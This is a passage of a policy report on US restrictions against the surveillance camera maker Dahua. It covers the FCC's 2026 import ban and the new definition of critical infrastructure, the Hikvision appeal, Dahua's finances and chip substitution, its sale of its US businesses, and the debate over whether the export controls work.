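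The FCC used the procedure on June 26, 2026, in *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026). The ban took effect on July 16 and applies to equipment added to the Covered List in 2024 or earlier, including Dahua's.

Installers and distributors had objected to the cost. One distributor said it had $200,000 of Hikvision inventory and that the brand accounted for a fifth of its revenue. The FCC replied that such losses did not outweigh the security risk and that other suppliers were available. It also refused to phase in the ban, because importers could have used the extra time to flood the market.

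The notice opens with a ban on "any covered equipment" from the earlier listings, but a Dahua camera is covered equipment only in a covered use. The FCC stated explicitly that the ban does not apply to imports and sales for other uses, a limit that many news reports omitted. The Huawei and ZTE listings have no such limit, so the ban on their equipment is much closer to what the headlines suggested.

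The covered uses are still fairly broad. Public safety includes police, fire and ambulance services. Government facilities include buildings that federal, state, local or tribal governments own or lease, so a town hall counts as well as a military base. The FCC also interprets "other national security purposes" to include some important commercial sites.

The FCC suspended only the part of the ban that covered critical infrastructure, until a new definition of that term took effect, because a court had thrown out the old one.

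### The new definition of critical infrastructure

Less than a month later, on July 22, the FCC adopted the new definition of critical infrastructure in its *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The FCC returned to a definition from the Patriot Act of 2001, which covers systems and assets so vital to the United States that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

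The FCC kept the 16 sectors and 55 functions as guidance but dropped the words "connected to". A site must now be used in one of the sectors to provide one of the functions, and it must also be vital to the country. A dry cleaner, for example, is part of the commercial economy but is not vital.

The new definition seems narrower than the old one, which had no obvious exemption for a business such as a dry cleaner, though Hikvision argued that the two hardly differed. But the FCC did not set a threshold of size or importance, so a seller must judge whether a regional food warehouse or a small hospital is "vital". Hikvision had proposed a fixed list of ten kinds of systems and assets, which would have been easier to apply. The FCC rejected it because it left out vital parts of sectors such as communications, food and health care.

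The definition took effect on October 13, 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The FCC's *Erratum* (2026) confirmed that the rule changes would start 30 days after publication in the Federal Register. Under the June notice, the suspension for critical infrastructure ended automatically when the definition took effect, so selling older Dahua cameras to monitor critical infrastructure became illegal that day.

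### Two cameras and three customers

Suppose a distributor has an older Dahua camera, which the FCC authorized before the November 2022 rules, and a new model without authorization. It offers both to a local police station, a large power plant and a corner shop. The police station is spending local money, and the power plant is important enough to count as vital. The FCC's rules on importing and selling the cameras then work out as follows:

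| Camera and customer | Before July 16, 2026 | July 16 to October 12 | Since October 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, police station | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Older model, power plant | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
| Older model, corner shop | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| New model, police station | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| New model, power plant | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| New model, corner shop | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal unless the FCC approves a compliance plan and authorizes the model |

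The corner shop's use is not covered, but the shop still cannot buy the new model because the FCC will not authorize it without an approved compliance plan. The FCC had not approved any plans by June 26, 2026. The new definition removed the FCC's stated reason for waiting, so it can now review them.

A police station or a power plant can keep the Dahua cameras it already has, but it cannot replace a broken one with the same model. Hytera asked the FCC to exempt spare parts and replacements. The FCC refused, saying an exemption would defeat the purpose of the ban.

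Since 2020, Section 889 has barred buyers such as the police station from using federal grants to buy Dahua cameras. It is also the rule that keeps the cameras out of federal buildings, because the FCC's marketing rules exempt devices sold for the US government's own use.

The ban is also harder to enforce because it applies only to covered uses. The same camera is legal in a shop but illegal in a police station, and an importer that sells through wholesalers may not know where each one will be used. A ban on all sales would be easier to enforce, but it would go beyond the uses that Congress named in 2018. The FCC says it could extend the ban to all uses if a new national security determination removed the limit.

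### Relabeled cameras, components and updates

A Dahua camera sold under another company's name is still on the Covered List. The FCC looks at who had substantial responsibility for or control over a device's design, development, manufacture or assembly. If Dahua assembles a camera from parts that the FCC has already authorized, the camera still counts as Dahua's.

These products are hard to identify. From March 1, 2027, online marketplaces selling a device they own or handle must display its FCC ID, the code that identifies its authorization. Marketplaces that only list other sellers' goods must do so from June 1. Used devices, small sellers and older listings are exempt. In August 2026, the FCC (2026) invited comments on further measures against relabeling, including lists of the hardware and software inside each device.

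The July order also restricts other companies' products that contain parts from listed companies. The FCC had already barred devices containing a ready-made radio unit from a listed company if that unit was covered equipment. It now applies a similar ban to "logic-bearing" hardware, which includes practically any digital chip. This ban applies if the FCC would have refused the finished device had the listed company made it. It affects new authorizations, and the FCC exempted applications filed before October 13, according to Pillsbury.

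Smalley (2026) reported in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* that the first two products to fall under the rule were a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera. Both contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary that markets chips for surveillance. The rule could also affect Dahua, because Huawei's listing is not limited to covered uses, so a new surveillance camera with a HiSilicon chip cannot get authorization for any customer. An approved compliance plan would not help Dahua sell such a camera, even to a small shop. Manufacturers may also struggle to check their parts, since there is no central list of the companies whose components trigger the ban, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

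Since the October 2025 order, companies may not modify covered equipment that the FCC has already authorized, and some software and firmware updates count as modifications. The FCC has waived this ban until 2029 for security updates to foreign-made drones and routers, because owners would otherwise go without fixes, but the waivers do not cover Dahua cameras. The FCC has also proposed a permanent exception for updates that reduce harm to consumers. This seems sensible because Dahua has a record of security flaws, and the June ban leaves its older cameras running in the places the FCC is most worried about.

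### The second court case

Hikvision has challenged the October 2025 order in the D.C. Circuit (No. 25-1274). It argues that the FCC has no authority to restrict devices it has already authorized. The FCC says that several laws give it this power and that it makes little sense to keep admitting old equipment it would refuse to authorize today.

The court heard the case on October 6, 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials* reported that the judges "did not seem persuaded" by Hikvision. Judges' questions don't always predict the result, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. A win for Hikvision could also undo the June ban for Dahua, because that ban relies on the disputed procedure. Police stations and power plants could then buy the older models again, although Section 889 would still prevent them from using federal grants to buy them.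 The freeze on new models would remain, since it comes from the 2022 order.

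## What the restrictions changed

Dahua's revenue in 2025 was RMB 32.7 billion (about $4.6 billion), 38% more than in 2018, the last full year before its Entity List designation. The restrictions did not cripple the company, but they helped push it to sell its American businesses and probably raised its costs. Their wider effect is hard to isolate because the pandemic and the debts of Chinese local governments hurt Dahua in the same years.

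### Chips and disks

In 2019, Dahua stood to lose American suppliers including Ambarella, a Californian designer of video processors, and Nvidia, whose chips ran analytics on servers. Dahua protested in a statement that the listing lacked "any factual basis" and said it had taken "various measures" in response.

Dahua evidently stockpiled supplies. According to its *2020 Annual Report* (2021), the company increased its stocks of key materials, prepared alternatives for critical parts and "significantly lowered reliance on the particular materials". The report describes these measures only in general terms and doesn't state how many months' supply of American chips Dahua held.

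Dahua was less exposed to the restrictions than a maker of phones or supercomputers would have been, because many surveillance cameras already used processors from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. But tighter controls on Huawei in 2020 cut HiSilicon off from the Taiwanese factories that made its chips. This may have disrupted Dahua's supplies more than Dahua's own listing did. Other chip designers, including Fullhan and SigmaStar in China and Novatek in Taiwan, filled much of the gap in the camera market.

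Storage is the clearest documented case of substitution. Dahua's *2023 Annual Report* describes a line of solid-state drives for video surveillance, the V800 series, with Chinese-made controllers and memory chips. A second line, for vehicles, is also made in China. But large surveillance systems keep most of their footage on hard disks, which are cheaper, and only Toshiba and two American companies, Seagate and Western Digital, make those in volume.

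Software has made it easier to switch processors. A neural network trained on one kind of chip normally needs converting before it will run well on another, and every chip family has its own tools for this. Dahua says it built a tool that compresses models and adapts them to many different chips. It also combined five models, for tasks such as detection and attribute analysis, into one, and reports that this raised its use of the available computing power by 30%. Both changes would make sense without sanctions, but they also reduce the damage from losing one chip supplier.

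By August 2025, Dahua was describing its supply market as stable overall. Its *2025 Semi-Annual Report* (2025) says it was developing second suppliers for parts that only one company made. As a listed company, Dahua has reasons to reassure its shareholders, but its sales show no sign of a serious shortage.

The restrictions may matter more for training large models like Xinghan, which takes far more powerful processors than running a camera does. But since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole, so Dahua would have trouble buying the best Nvidia chips even if Commerce took it off the Entity List.

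### Revenue and profit

Dahua's headline profits are a poor guide to how the restrictions affected it, because they include large one-off gains in several years. The last column of this table excludes these gains. All figures are in billions of RMB.

| Year | Revenue | Net profit | Net profit without one-off items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 23.67 | 2.53 | 2.50 |
| 2019 | 26.15 | 3.19 | 3.02 |
| 2020 | 26.47 | 3.90 | 2.74 |
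| 2021 | 32.84 | 3.38 | 3.10 |
| 2022 | 30.57 | 2.32 | 1.58 |
| 2023 | 32.22 | 7.36 | 2.96 |
| 2024 | 32.18 | 2.91 | 2.35 |
| 2025 | 32.74 | 3.86 | – |

The figures up to 2023 come from the company's annual reports. Revenue for 2024 comes from Stock Analysis' *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Income Statement* (2026), and the 2025 results come from Quartr's *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Co. (002236) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). The 2024 profits are calculated from the percentage changes in Quartr's *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Co. (002236) Q4 2024 earnings summary*.

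Dahua's net profit rose 22% in 2020, the first full year after the listing, because of RMB 1.14 billion in gains from selling long-term assets. Without one-off items, profit fell 9%, so the rise in net profit is not proof that the sanctions failed.

The 2024 results are misleading in the opposite direction. Net profit fell by 61%, and the title of Memoori's *Dahua Navigating 60% Profit Decline and Strategic Shift After US Divestiture* mentions the fall alongside the company's US exit. But in 2023 Dahua booked RMB 4.78 billion in gains on asset sales. That year it sold its shares in Leapmotor, an electric car company that Dahua co-founder Zhu Jiangming started in 2015, according to Gasgoo's *Top stories of Leapmotor in 2024*. The sale probably accounts for most of the gains. Without one-off items, profit fell by about 21% in 2024. The disappearance of one-off gains explains roughly 86% of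 the drop in net profit.

A 21% fall is still bad, and the longer trend is worse than the revenue figures suggest. Dahua's profit before one-off items fell from 10.5% of revenue in 2018 to 7.3% in 2024. Some of that drop may be the cost of sanctions, such as redesigning products around new chips and complying with more rules. Research spending rose from under 10% of revenue in 2018 to 13% in 2025, enough to account for most of the drop, but the accounts don't separate work on replacing American parts from work on AI models that Dahua would have done anyway.

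Dahua's growth has also slowed, and its revenue in 2025 was almost the same as in 2021. The Chinese economy is at least as plausible a cause as the US restrictions. Dahua warns that indebted local governments, which are among its most important customers, have delayed tenders and stretched out projects.

Profit recovered by 33% in 2025, though one-off items again inflated the figure. In the first half of that year, net profit rose 37%, but only 2% excluding them. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue grew 10% and net profit 7%, according to Quartr, while cash flow declined.

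Despite the restrictions, the share of Dahua's revenue from outside mainland China initially rose, from 37.0% in 2019 to 39.6% in 2020. Sales outside the mainland grew by 8% in 2020, while domestic sales fell by 3%. Some of that growth came from pandemic products. Hikvision, which faces many of the same restrictions, earned 29% of its revenue abroad in 2025, about the same share as in 2016. Its total revenue was flat in 2025 and its profit rose by 19%. Comparing the two companies can't show what either would have earned without sanctions, because both faced the restrictions and depend on Chinese public spending.

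### Leaving the American market

American companies could still buy from Dahua after the listing. Reuters reported in April 2020 that Amazon had bought 1,500 thermal cameras from Dahua for close to $10 million to screen its workers for fever. The purchase was legal because the ban on federal contractors using covered equipment did not take effect until that August.

It is unclear how useful the cameras were for detecting Covid. A thermal camera measures infrared radiation from a person's skin, and software uses that to estimate body temperature. Skin is cooler than the body's core, and cold air cools it further. Dahua advertised accuracy to within 0.3°C when the camera was paired with a black body, a heated device of known temperature that the camera uses to correct its readings. That figure describes how accurately the system reads the temperature of a surface, and gives little indication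 of how many feverish workers it would catch. Many people with Covid also had no fever. IPVM tested fever-screening devices from several manufacturers and found that some adjusted unusual readings toward normal, which can hide a real fever.

Dahua was already losing standing in the industry. The Security Industry Association, the main American trade group for surveillance companies, expelled it in 2021. The Record's *Dahua, Hikvision out of security camera industry group* reports that the association gave no formal explanation. IPVM had filed an ethics complaint over the Uyghur alerts in November 2020. Hikvision, facing a similar complaint, resigned soon after Dahua's expulsion and accused IPVM of "bullying".

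Ordinary shoppers mostly knew Dahua's products through Lorex, a consumer brand that Dahua bought in 2018 for about $29 million. Home Depot and Best Buy stopped selling Lorex cameras in 2021, although no law required them to, since the cameras were still legal for home use. In late 2022, Dahua sold Lorex, its best-known brand in American homes, to the Taiwanese company Skywatch for $72 million, more than twice what it had paid.

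Dahua also sold its professional business in the US. On January 3, 2024, it signed an agreement to sell its remaining American subsidiary, Dahua Technology USA, for $15 million to Central Motion Picture USA, part of a Taiwanese film company, Lee (2024) reported in *In the News*. Dahua didn't give a reason, but the FCC had been refusing to authorize its new models for more than a year, so the subsidiary had no new products to sell and wasn't worth much.

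*Dahua selling North American business to Taiwan company* identifies the buyer as Luminys, which makes lights for film sets and describes itself as a subsidiary of Central Motion Picture's American arm. Luminys was an odd buyer, but it had some connection to the trade because it shared a chairman with Foxlink, a Taiwanese electronics company that makes camera modules. A letter to dealers called the buyer a "reputable" Taiwanese manufacturer and promised them the same sales team, technical support and contacts as before.

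The two sales show that Dahua gave up its American subsidiaries, but not that Americans stopped using its cameras, because a new owner can keep buying Dahua hardware and sell it under its own brand. Lorex's troubles also continued after its sale, and Texas sued the company in February 2026, more than three years after Skywatch bought it.

### What other governments did

American allies have mostly acted on security grounds, and more narrowly than the United States. In November 2022, the British government told departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the manufacturer was subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese organizations to assist state intelligence work. It also told them to disconnect such cameras from core networks and consider removing them before any scheduled upgrade. Shops, private landlords and most local councils could still buy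 the cameras.

Australia focused on equipment already installed. In February 2023, an audit by James Paterson, an opposition senator, counted more than 900 Hikvision and Dahua devices at over 250 government sites. The defense minister, Richard Marles, promised to find and remove the ones in his department's buildings. A ban on new purchases alone would leave existing cameras in place, and a camera can stay up for ten years.

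In 2021, the European Parliament voted to remove Hikvision's thermal cameras from its own premises, but that decision didn't involve Dahua. Dahua was still selling cameras in Germany, France and the Netherlands in 2023, including the ones with skin color analytics.

These measures restricted where governments could install Dahua cameras. Unlike the Entity List, they did not limit the parts Dahua could buy. They also did not require Dahua to change its conduct in Xinjiang.

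Investors had a mixed response. In 2021 the United States barred Americans from buying shares in certain Chinese military and surveillance companies. The ban covered Hikvision and, later that year, Leon Technology, Dahua's partner on the Qiemo project. It did not cover Dahua. Even if some investors sold their shares on principle, Dahua could raise money elsewhere, as China Mobile's investment in 2023 showed.

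Dahua joined the UN Global Compact in August 2023, and the compact's *Company Information* page lists it as an active participant. Companies join this voluntary scheme by committing to principles on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption, and then report on their own progress, so membership is weak evidence of good conduct.

### Safe cities abroad

Dahua kept expanding in countries that had not restricted it. It said in its 2020 report that it would "copy the application mode of domestic government business" abroad. In practice, that means selling cities and police forces the cameras, software and control room as one package. Dahua's 2023 report listed a group company in the United States. By mid-2025 that company was no longer listed, and Dahua had added companies in Egypt and Abu Dhabi. It was also signing a smaller share of its foreign contracts in dollars.

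The Military Police of São Paulo, the Brazilian state's uniformed police force, run a face recognition system with Dahua cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts*. Corsight, an Israeli company, supplies the recognition technology. Dahua therefore supplies the hardware, and the project is not an example of Heart of City or ethnicity detection spreading abroad.

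The article has no figures on arrests, false matches or crime. According to the article, Latin America's high murder rates make it an ideal market for testing surveillance equipment. That explains why police there would want the cameras, but not whether the cameras work. A fall in crime after installation would be weak evidence that they do, because crime rates change for many reasons. A useful test would compare areas that got cameras with similar areas that didn't, and count the people police stopped by mistake.

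The same article suggests that Dahua's foreign ambitions may explain why it left its Xinjiang projects, all of which dated from 2016 and 2017. This is a plausible guess about motive, because a company that wants to sell to foreign governments has a reason to drop its most notorious contracts, but Latin American police forces have shown little concern about Xinjiang.

### Do the export controls work?

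Supporters argue that the controls deny Dahua useful parts and raise its costs. Their best evidence is in Dahua's accounts. The company had to build up inventory and find new suppliers, its profit excluding one-off items fell in the first full year of the controls, and in 2024 its underlying margin was still well below the 2018 level. Replacing parts also takes engineers away from other work, even when it succeeds.

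Critics respond that Dahua found replacements anyway. Its revenue reached a new high two years after the listing, its gross margin rose to nearly 41% in 2025, and it now sells drives built on Chinese memory. Most surveillance cameras do not need the most advanced chips, so they are among the easier products for China to make without American help. Chinese buyers provided 60% of Dahua's revenue in 2020, and US rules do not stop Chinese police forces from buying Chinese cameras.

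The critics have the better case on parts. The controls seem to have raised Dahua's costs more than they have blocked its supply. But Dahua can rely less on demand in China than it once could. If Chinese local governments cannot pay their bills, Dahua needs foreign customers more, and the restrictions on selling to them do more damage.

Another argument for the controls holds whether or not they weaken Dahua. An American chipmaker arguably shouldn't help build a system for tracking Uyghurs, even if a Chinese chipmaker will supply the chips instead. On this view, the controls succeed whenever they keep American parts out. But American suppliers lose sales, and the Uyghurs may be no safer.

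Supporters also argue that the controls make complicity commercially risky. The expulsion from the trade association, the retailers' decisions and the exit from Xinjiang fit this claim, but the timing supports it less clearly. The association acted after IPVM exposed the Uyghur alerts, more than a year after the listing, so journalism probably mattered at least as much as export law. Dahua offered "real-time Uyghur warnings" in documents dated after the listing, and it kept some of its Xinjiang projects until 2024.

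A listing can work faster on a company with more to lose. In February 2024, Commerce listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, because Egypt had used its technology for mass web monitoring and censorship. Sandvine replaced its leadership and began leaving dozens of countries, and Commerce removed it from the list that October. Sandvine relied heavily on Western suppliers and customers. Dahua has a huge home market and a government that regards the sanctions as illegitimate, so a listing gives Washington much less leverage over it.

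The last dispute is about motives. Critics say the United States weakens both its arguments by citing espionage in one rule and human rights in another. Dahua can dismiss the human rights charge as a pretext for protecting American companies, and it can answer the security charge with certificates and firmware checks that have nothing to do with Uyghurs. The two grounds do get mixed up. Lee, for example, wrongly attributes Dahua's 2019 listing to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which Congress passed in 2021.

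The mix of restrictions also gives Dahua less reason to reform if it expects to stay banned whatever it does. Leaving Xinjiang might help it argue for removal from the Entity List, but would not affect the restrictions under Section 889 or the FCC's rules.

Supporters of the restrictions can fairly reply that the laws are separate and state their grounds, and that a company can be both a security risk and complicit in repression. Citing both grounds may also persuade more buyers to avoid Dahua, since a town council that has never thought about Xinjiang may still worry about who can watch its cameras. This reply answers the charge of inconsistency better than it addresses the problem of incentives. The Commerce Department could address the incentive problem by publishing what Dahua would have to do to get off the Entity List, such as removing ethnicity functions from its products and letting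 outsiders check.
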